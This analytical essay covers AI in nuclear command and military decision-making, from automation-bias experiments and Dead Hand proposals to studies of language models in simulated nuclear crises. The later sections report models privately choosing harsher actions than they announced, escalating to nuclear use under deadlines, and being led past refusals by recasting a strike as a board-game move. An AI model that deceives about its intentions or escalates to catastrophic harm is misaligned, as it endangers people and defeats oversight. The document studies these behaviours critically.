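Keating calls the ship incident a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has reported what the analyst was thinking, and an analyst who was in a hurry would have sent the same report as one who trusted the chatbot. Experiments can better distinguish between these explanations.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on automated aids in 1999. Students did a simulated flying task, some with gauges and an automated aid that was usually right, and others with only the gauges. Students with the aid responded correctly to events it missed 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 percent took it, even though their accurate gauges showed it was wrong.

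In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military decisions in an experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to identify whether a military aircraft belonged to their own side. Depending on their group, they received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which let the researchers compare trust in the two. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

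People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and how the adviser was described also made a difference. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving them from distrust to unearned trust. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models, and most of them presumably have a little knowledge of AI.

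The participants were members of the public, though, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Professionals might be more careful, or they might defer to the system more after seeing it be right hundreds of times.

Evidence from real operations involves professionals but is much messier. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that early in the Gaza war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. If they approved every recommendation, the approval step would not have reduced that error rate.

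The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, is a weaker example because it is unclear how much AI contributed. The strike killed at least 150 civilians, many of them children, according to the AI Incident Database's *United States Military*. The military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, but outdated data probably caused the strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that people had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that separate computer systems did not share information. An AI tool that had read the note might have prevented the strike.

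The pace may have mattered as much as anyone's trust in the software. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so each target could have received far more than 86 seconds of attention, but the number of targets left little time to recheck old files. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This should catch outdated data when the system has newer data, but it cannot catch a mistake that the system repeats when it rechecks.

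Officials disagree about how to use the time AI saves. In May 2026 a Pentagon official described AI as a means of finding targets and striking them faster, while people at Special Operations Command talked about giving troops more time, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Giving troops more time is better suited to preventing automation bias, but the false report about the ship came from Special Operations Command's Pacific headquarters.

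### The ship and the Cold War alarms

A person approved each step toward boarding the Chinese ship, so the operation had a human in the loop throughout. But the error occurred before anyone was asked to decide. The commanders had been told as settled fact that the ship carried nuclear components, and their decision may have been sensible given that information.

Adding more reviewers at that stage does little to catch a false claim. Suppose three officers review an operation, and each has an even chance of noticing a false claim if he examines the evidence himself. All three would miss it about one time in eight. If they all read the same report and consider only what to do about it, they will miss it every time, and the next person will be more confident in the claim because three officers signed off.

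The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 also began somewhere between the raw data and the people reading the result, but those officers could quickly compare their displays with the sensors. The raw intelligence about the ship did not appear beside the conclusion, and aircraft had taken off before anyone went back to it. Time pressure does not excuse this, since a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, while the missile's flight takes 30 minutes.

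The format of messages and reports contributed to the problem in both periods. The analyst's report looked like any other intelligence report, much as NORAD's test messages had looked like real warnings. NORAD changed its message format after June 1980, and the military could similarly label any conclusion that a chatbot reached and attach the material the chatbot used.

The error in 2026 was more dangerous than the one in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced obvious nonsense. A chatbot is much more likely to produce a claim that fits the situation, and a report of nuclear components on a ship in the region was easy to believe during a war with Iran. In this respect, the report resembles the more realistic alarm of November 1979. Petrov had reason to distrust his satellites, but a commander who does not know that software wrote a report has no similar reason to doubt it.

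The records of the Cold War alarms were also better. Hart and Goldwater could count the warning conferences and show how few had become serious. CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before, but didn't say how many times. Probably nobody has a count, because different parts of the military use different AI tools and have no common standard for checking the output.

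## 2019–2026: Proposals for automatic retaliation and tests of whether such threats are believed

None of these systems could launch a nuclear weapon. In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) that the United States might need one that could. They worried that there would be too little time to respond to an attack, because a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch and radars might miss a stealthy one until it was very close. They proposed that the president decide in advance how to answer various kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

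They also considered three alternatives. The United States could invest in a stronger second strike, for example by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before retaliating. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near Russia and China so that their leaders had equally little time to respond, and hope that this frightened them into arms control.

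Lowther and McGiffin also had doubts about AI, because a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practice nuclear war that way. In places they suggested that AI should only help people detect an attack and pick a response, and they concluded that the choice among the options was not their main concern. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That October, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered the mostly critical reactions by saying that the title was deliberately provocative and the argument more nuanced. Field's summary was still a fair description of the option in the title. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in a follow-up, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", which War on the Rocks published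 in March 2024.

The comparison with the Soviet Dead Hand, Perimeter, is misleading because Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with leaders. A system meant to beat a missile that arrives in six minutes would have to act on sensor reports before anything exploded, which amounts to launch on warning without a president's decision. Such a system would have started a war in November 1979 if it had relied on NORAD's displays, which falsely showed a Soviet attack.

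### Whether the warning time has really shrunk

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answered that the new Russian weapons had changed much less than Lowther and McGiffin thought. Over a long distance, the Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they would not know exactly where it would land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could destroy a port but not reach the headquarters of U.S. Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do threaten Washington, but they have for decades.

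His point about cruise missiles is the weakest of the three, because an old danger can still be serious. But automation would not remove that danger either, because a faster computer cannot respond to a stealthy missile that the sensors never detect.

O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the information available in a crisis. Go players can see every stone on the board, but an enemy preparing for war will feed false data to the other side's sensors and may attack the satellites and communications lines that carry the true data. A system that reacted to every lost feed would be dangerous, but one that ignored lost feeds might miss a real attack. AI has become much better at interpreting incomplete information since 2019, but engineers still have no data from a real nuclear war to test it on, and an enemy would be trying to deceive it.

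O'Brien was more hopeful about AI as an aid to analysts. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis. A program that had connected them in October could have warned Kennedy about the warheads before he decided whether to invade.

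For retaliation itself, O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, letters of last resort for submarine commanders, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. These measures are more convincing than an automatic launch because submarines at sea can wait longer than six minutes to fire, but they need a valid order from someone who is still alive, or instructions for what to do if no order comes. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the arms-control specialists Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, concludes that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does.

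Opinion has mostly gone against Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan described a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing a nuclear launch.

### The steering wheel and the doomsday machine

Lowther and McGiffin mainly worried that the United States might be unable to retaliate. An older argument for automation is that opponents might doubt its willingness to do so. If both sides can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat may be suicidal, so an opponent has reason to suspect a bluff.

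Thomas Schelling described a way to make a self-destructive threat believable, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One cannot plausibly threaten to jump, since he would die too, but he can move closer to the edge. This makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other climber may give in to avoid it. A state can similarly increase the risk of war without deciding to start one, by raising its alert level or delegating launch authority.

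A more extreme method comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, pointed out in *On Escalation* (1965) that this fails if the other driver is not watching or has thrown out his own wheel.

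Five years earlier, in *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn had imagined an extreme version of the idea, a doomsday machine deep underground that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine did well on most of these criteria but was not controllable. Kahn rejected it because even a very good deterrent might fail once, and this one would then kill too many people, too automatically.

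Kahn also described a version with a longer list of triggers. The United States would publish a sort of criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected a violation. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own machine in response. If the two codes conflicted, there might be nothing either government could do without triggering one of the machines.

### How much belief a threat needs

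A simple calculation shows when automation could help. Suppose a challenger gains G by acting if nobody punishes it and loses L if somebody does. It believes the chance of punishment is p. On average it gains (1 − p)G and loses pL, so acting is a bad bet when:

p > G/(G + L)

The threshold is about 1 percent (1/101) if L is 100 times G, 10 percent if L is nine times G, and 50 percent if L and G are equal.

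In a nuclear attack on American cities, L is enormous. If Russian leaders think there is a 5 percent chance that some surviving American would order retaliation, that is already five times the chance needed to deter them. A machine that raised the chance to 95 percent would add the risk of an accident without adding any deterrence.

Automation can strengthen deterrence only if a human leader's threat would fail to deter. Suppose a government threatens nuclear war over a small piece of territory, and the challenger will back down only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at least 10 percent. If it sees a 5 percent chance that a human leader would retaliate and a 50 percent chance that a machine would, the machine would deter it and the leader would not. The gain is therefore greatest for threats that a sensible person would be least likely to carry out.

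The formula leaves out what happens if the challenger does nothing. A leader who expects to be overthrown or attacked unless he acts has a larger G, and may need to believe in a much higher chance of punishment before he holds back.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find automated threats more believable. They used a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. President Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The participants, all British, read different versions of the warning:

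- **Ambiguous:** Russia's radars and satellites could detect such an attack. Putin does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control:** Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In the first study, the text added that Putin would make the final decision.
- **Explicit and automated:** Russia's AI would launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft.

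The automated version has a much looser trigger than Perimeter, which requires nuclear explosions. It could start a nuclear war because aircraft had taken off. It is also much closer to Kahn's criminal code than to Perimeter, since its purpose is to protect a conquest.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three studies. In the first, all 800 members of the public read the ambiguous warning, and then about half read each of the two explicit ones. The second study used about 1,060 people and dropped the blunt statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third used 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read all three versions, with the explicit ones in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

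| Study | Believed chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing Putin's line | Believed chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

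Explicit threats were also more credible than ambiguous ones, whether or not the launch was automated. In the first study, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the ambiguous warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3 percent with the ambiguous warning to 38.5 percent with the explicit human threat, and automating the threat raised it almost no further.

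The explicit threats had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, favor more military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to strengthen these reactions further, but it did not do so significantly, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed people about as much as it could.

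The MPs thought the automated threat was no more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. The journal version of the study, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), offers two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

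Either could be right, but the result may also be partly chance. Nine percent of 117 is about ten or eleven people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale of support and opposition was only 0.18 points. It is also odd that the public samples showed a robust effect on belief and a less reliable one on willingness to fight, while the MPs showed the reverse.

The answers also show that a 1 percent threshold would be far too low for this kind of crisis. By the formula, an MP who put the chance of nuclear use at 39 percent and still wanted to cross Putin's line would have to value defending Estonia nearly two-thirds as much as avoiding a nuclear attack. Some MPs might, since abandoning an ally could destroy NATO and invite further invasions, but survey respondents may not treat percentages so literally.

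### What the respondents did not have to decide

The most important limit of the experiments is that participants did not have to judge whether the machine existed. They read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz included this confirmation, and a similar one for the human-controlled threat, so that they could compare two strong threats. Real governments would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing, and they would probably doubt the automated threat more than the human-controlled one.

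The scenario was also hypothetical, and respondents could not answer the threat with one of their own. A real NATO government might warn that it would hold Putin personally responsible for anything the machine did, or send Estonia help that stayed just below the threshold for retaliation. In the first study, explicit threats reduced support even for military help below that threshold, but a survey cannot show what allies would do after several days of argument and bargaining.

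History gives some reason to be skeptical of threats like this one. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the loss of territory. India, which also had nuclear weapons, fought back. Pakistan had not automated anything, so the case does not show how a machine would have affected India's decision.

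In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), written for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects they found, of 9 to 13 percentage points, as meaningful but modest. They oppose automating nuclear launches but worry that a government losing a conventional war might try it.

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea has gone further than any other country in publicly threatening automatic nuclear retaliation. Under a September 2022 law, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, its forces will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. They would follow a plan decided in advance.

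"Automatically" probably refers to pre-delegated authority rather than a machine. According to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda thought it might mean that a senior official would authorize strikes if Kim was dead. It could also mean that missile units have standing orders. Either arrangement would be much like Eisenhower's, except that North Korea has announced it.

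The announcement makes sense as a deterrent. South Korea and the United States have practiced attacks on the North Korean leadership, and the same law gives Kim sole command of the nuclear forces. If retaliation depends on him alone, an enemy might reasonably hope to prevent it by killing him. The ordinary threat that a human would order retaliation could therefore fall short here, and delegation could add real deterrence. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean government research institute IFANS, likewise interprets the command provisions as part of an effort to make the country's nuclear posture more credible.

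But the trigger condition is very broad. It requires no nuclear explosion, no loss of contact and no proof that Kim is dead. During a conventional war, a South Korean missile might hit a communications center that also serves the nuclear forces. An officer could then conclude that the command system was in danger and launch, even if Kim was alive and trying to negotiate.

South Korea has its own plan, called Kill Chain, to strike first if a North Korean nuclear attack appears imminent. Jun Bong-geun, a former South Korean presidential adviser, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the two countries' doctrines could collide. If North Korean crews prepared their missiles because they feared a decapitation strike, they would look like they were preparing to attack, and a South Korean strike to stop them would meet the condition in the North Korean law. Jun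 also notes that the law requires nuclear forces to be ready to launch under any circumstances, which is risky for a country whose safety and security systems are probably poor. Analysts cited in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* warned that delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation.

It is unclear whether Kim has given anyone this authority. A dictator has good reason not to hand nuclear weapons to officers who might turn against him, so Kim may prefer to let his enemies believe that he has. Later developments point mostly toward central control. North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026 and published the text that November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the changes strengthened Kim's authority,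 and *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) specifies that this included his authority over the nuclear forces. A leader with complete authority can still delegate some of it in advance, as American presidents did, but the constitutional change is not evidence that Kim has.

The consequences of a mistake are growing with North Korea's arsenal. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the number of weapons at 60 to 100 as of July 2026, with enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. Han also describes realistic exercises in which North Korean forces simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts.

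### Medvedev's reference to the Dead Hand

In the summer of 2025, President Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, called each new ultimatum a step toward war, and Trump told him to watch his words. On July 31, Medvedev replied on social media that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand," a nickname for Perimeter, could be.

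The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov played down the exchange, saying that American submarines were always on duty anyway and that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

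This was a poor test of whether people believe in automatic retaliation. Medvedev did not command Russia's nuclear forces, and he did not claim that anyone had activated Perimeter. Perimeter also could not have enforced what he wanted, since an American deadline for a ceasefire would not set off its sensors. Trump responded to Medvedev's remarks in general, and it is impossible to tell whether the mention of the Dead Hand made any difference.

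However, the exchange shows that such a threat can provoke a show of force instead of restraint. The submarines probably made little military difference, because American missile submarines on patrol could already reach Russia. In a more serious crisis, Russian officers might have interpreted the same announcement as preparation for an attack.

### Proving that a machine is in control

A government cannot see whether software controls an opponent's missiles, whereas a driver playing chicken can see the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Even if a state did share it, the enemy could not be sure that the missiles were running the same code, or that nobody would replace it later.

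A demonstration does little to prove that a threat of automatic retaliation is real. American intelligence at first saw nothing remarkable in the 1984 test of the Soviet Perimeter system. A government could invite foreign observers to a test, but they would learn only that the system could launch a missile that day, not whether it would be switched on during a later crisis.

An opponent may find other evidence more persuasive. Spies or intercepted messages might confirm the claim, and a public announcement might add weight because the leader's reputation could suffer if it turned out to be a lie. Schwartz and Horowitz also think the claim would be easier to believe from a government that was losing a war, or from a dictator known to distrust his officers, who might prefer to rely on a machine.

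The threat can deter an opponent who is unsure whether the machine is real. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is real, a 95 percent chance that a real one would fire, and a 5 percent chance that a human leader would fire if there is no machine. The total chance of punishment is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23 percent, which is enough to deter him if his threshold is 10 percent.

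But this also means a bluff could work as well as a real machine, without the risk of an accident. An opponent who realizes this should trust the claim less. If he lowers his estimate that the machine is real from 20 to 2 percent, his estimate of the total chance of retaliation falls to about 7 percent, and the threat no longer deters him.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, and it kept both American pre-delegation and Perimeter from having their full deterrent effect. Lowther and McGiffin write that after learning about Perimeter, the United States signaled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If true, this would be an important example of an automated system changing an opponent's plans. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the surprise in Washington when Blair described Perimeter in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

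A government that wants its threat of automatic retaliation to be believed would have to reveal at least the trigger condition. But an opponent who knows the exact trigger can stop just short of it and still do almost as much harm. The opponent might also fake the condition or attack the sensors that detect it. If the government leaves the condition vague, the opponent may trigger retaliation by mistake.

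Finally, an owner who can turn the machine off has not fully committed himself, and an opponent can try to make him turn it off. In the Estonia scenario, NATO could announce that its aircraft would take off in 24 hours. Putin would then have a day to decide whether to leave the machine on, which is nearly the same decision he would have faced without the machine. Removing the off switch would make the threat stronger, but Putin could not prove that he had removed it, and he would lose his only way to stop a launch on a false alarm.

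As a compromise, a switch could take an hour to turn off automatic retaliation. This would commit its owner to retaliating against a sudden attack but let him back down in a slow crisis. In June 1980, however, American officers recognized false data within minutes, and with such a switch they would have had to wait an hour for automatic retaliation to turn off.

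## 2024–2026: Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Perimeter, Eisenhower's instructions and the machine in the Estonia experiments all depend on a trigger condition that somebody wrote in advance. A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, can respond to a description of a situation without one, so nobody can tell from its orders what it would do in a nuclear crisis. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out by putting models in simulated crises.

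In a typical study, researchers write a prompt that tells the model to act as a country's leader or adviser, describes a crisis and lists the possible actions, from concessions or talks up to a nuclear attack. The model picks an action and usually gives a reason. In longer simulations, a program works out the consequences and starts the next turn. The researchers score the choices by severity, and they repeat the same prompt many times because it can produce different answers.

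Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first such simulations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, a single model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-4-Base was the worst, and the only one whose developer had not trained it on people's ratings of its answers. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, summarize that study as finding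 that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses shifted when the scenario changed.

### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the most detailed study so far, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Payne loosely based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

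On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions were eight concessions; a return to the starting positions; 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional steps; and ten nuclear steps. Payne assigned each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

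The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each has 14 results, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Nuclear threat against cities (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
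| All-out nuclear attack (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games, or 95 percent. This figure led to coverage such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A LessWrong essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11 percent of its actions. Both figures can be right because an average game had about 31 choices, two on each of roughly 16 turns. If each choice had a 10 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one use per game would be 1 − 0.9^31, or about 96 percent. The share of games makes it sound as if the models used nuclear weapons constantly, but it is the better measure of danger because one nuclear strike is enough to start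 a nuclear war.

The 95 percent figure is probably a little too high, because the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats but rank above the rungs for actual strikes. A model that threatened cities without firing anything therefore seems to count as having used tactical weapons, and Payne mentions three such threats.

To imitate accidents and unauthorized launches, Payne's program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three rungs higher. It never substituted a milder action. Models reached the top rung, an all-out attack, three times. Two of these were accidents involving GPT-5.2, which had chosen 950 and 725. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack deliberately. The LessWrong essay is right that GPT-5.2's 14 percent rate of all-out attacks reflects the random replacements more than the model's choices, although those choices were still extreme.

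### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a distant limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the end won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six results and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight and won six. Claude, which had treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness, went from winning all six of its open-ended games against other models to winning two of six with a deadline.

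Payne concludes that a model that looks safe without time pressure may be dangerous with it. The warning is reasonable, and presidents and duty officers faced similar pressure when they had only minutes to respond. But he concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, and the scenarios with deadlines also had the most alarming wording. In one, Payne wrote that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, he wrote that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A fairer test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

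In the first-strike scenario, both sides apparently received the same briefing, that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack. Each therefore had a warning that might be false, and the list of actions included no way to check it. The officers in 1979 and 1980 ended their false alarms by looking at the sensors, but Payne's models could only choose how far to escalate.

### Bluffs, threats and concessions

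Payne measured deception by comparing the models' announcements with their actions. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude reliably did what it announced when little was at stake, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it exceeded its announced level 70 percent of the time. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose several nuclear strikes on the turn before the deadline.

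The game's design encouraged some of this behavior. Models had to submit an announcement and an action separately, and Payne's profile of one leader described him as cunning and known for unpredictable behavior. Gemini was partly repeating its instructions when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted.

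Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 percent of those rated 450 or higher. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which models chose 45 times.

Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. The game's rules explain at least part of it, because a side lost territory if it conceded while its opponent pressed on, and it gained nothing that the game counted. Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba would have looked like a defeat in this game. A real leader might accept such a defeat to avoid millions of deaths, which the game did not count.

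### The same model in other tests

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also expected to see escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes their simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in which the models wrote their own moves and set their own goals. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided war again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. Because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, they cannot say whether the difference from Payne's results is due to the lack of assigned goals or the models' freedom to write their own moves.

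RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes further simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Payne's games, by contrast, always produced a winner.

Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, ran by far the largest test. They wrote 76 crises based on research about real disputes, along with 75 scenarios about other nuclear policy, and asked eight models to recommend an action. In a crisis, the model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent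 of those answers.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. He told the models that the leadership expected to win, and he did not mention civilians. Several models had refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Five of the nine launched in most runs of every version, even when their side was already winning.

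GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger studies:

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Many decisions against a nuclear-armed rival | 1 of 6 results |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with defeat at a fixed turn | 8 of 8 results |
| Touchent | One decision, with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in each of 76 crises | Under 2% of answers |

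Payne's rows cover whole games and the other rows cover single decisions, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Even so, no single figure describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons, so any figure needs a description of the game it came from.

### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect the rules of the games. Payne thinks that later training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could override.

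The evidence supports the view that both the model and the game affect escalation. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities in a 16-turn game. The rules were the same, so the models must have made the difference. But the differences among GPT-5.2's own results can only come from the situation and the wording. Nobody has yet tested the effect of the training texts separately.

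Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation before acting. The added words cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks, although there had been only about six in the ten original runs. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, reduced the score by up to 48 percent.

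Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result doesn't quite support this, because the simulation did not measure whether a country achieved anything besides avoiding escalation. Prompt wording can also increase escalation. When Touchent instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English, the model's launch rate in a game it was already winning rose from 40 to 93 percent. When the same English prompt instructed it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent.

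The models' recommendations also depend on which country is named. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. A pattern in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, is harder to defend. In one scenario, a country could save 1,000 of its civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the victims were Chinese and in none when they were American. Opus 5.5, from the same family, did not show this pattern. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs in which the two sides were level, and Opus 4.6 launched in none. A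 result for one version is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

### The missing human comparison

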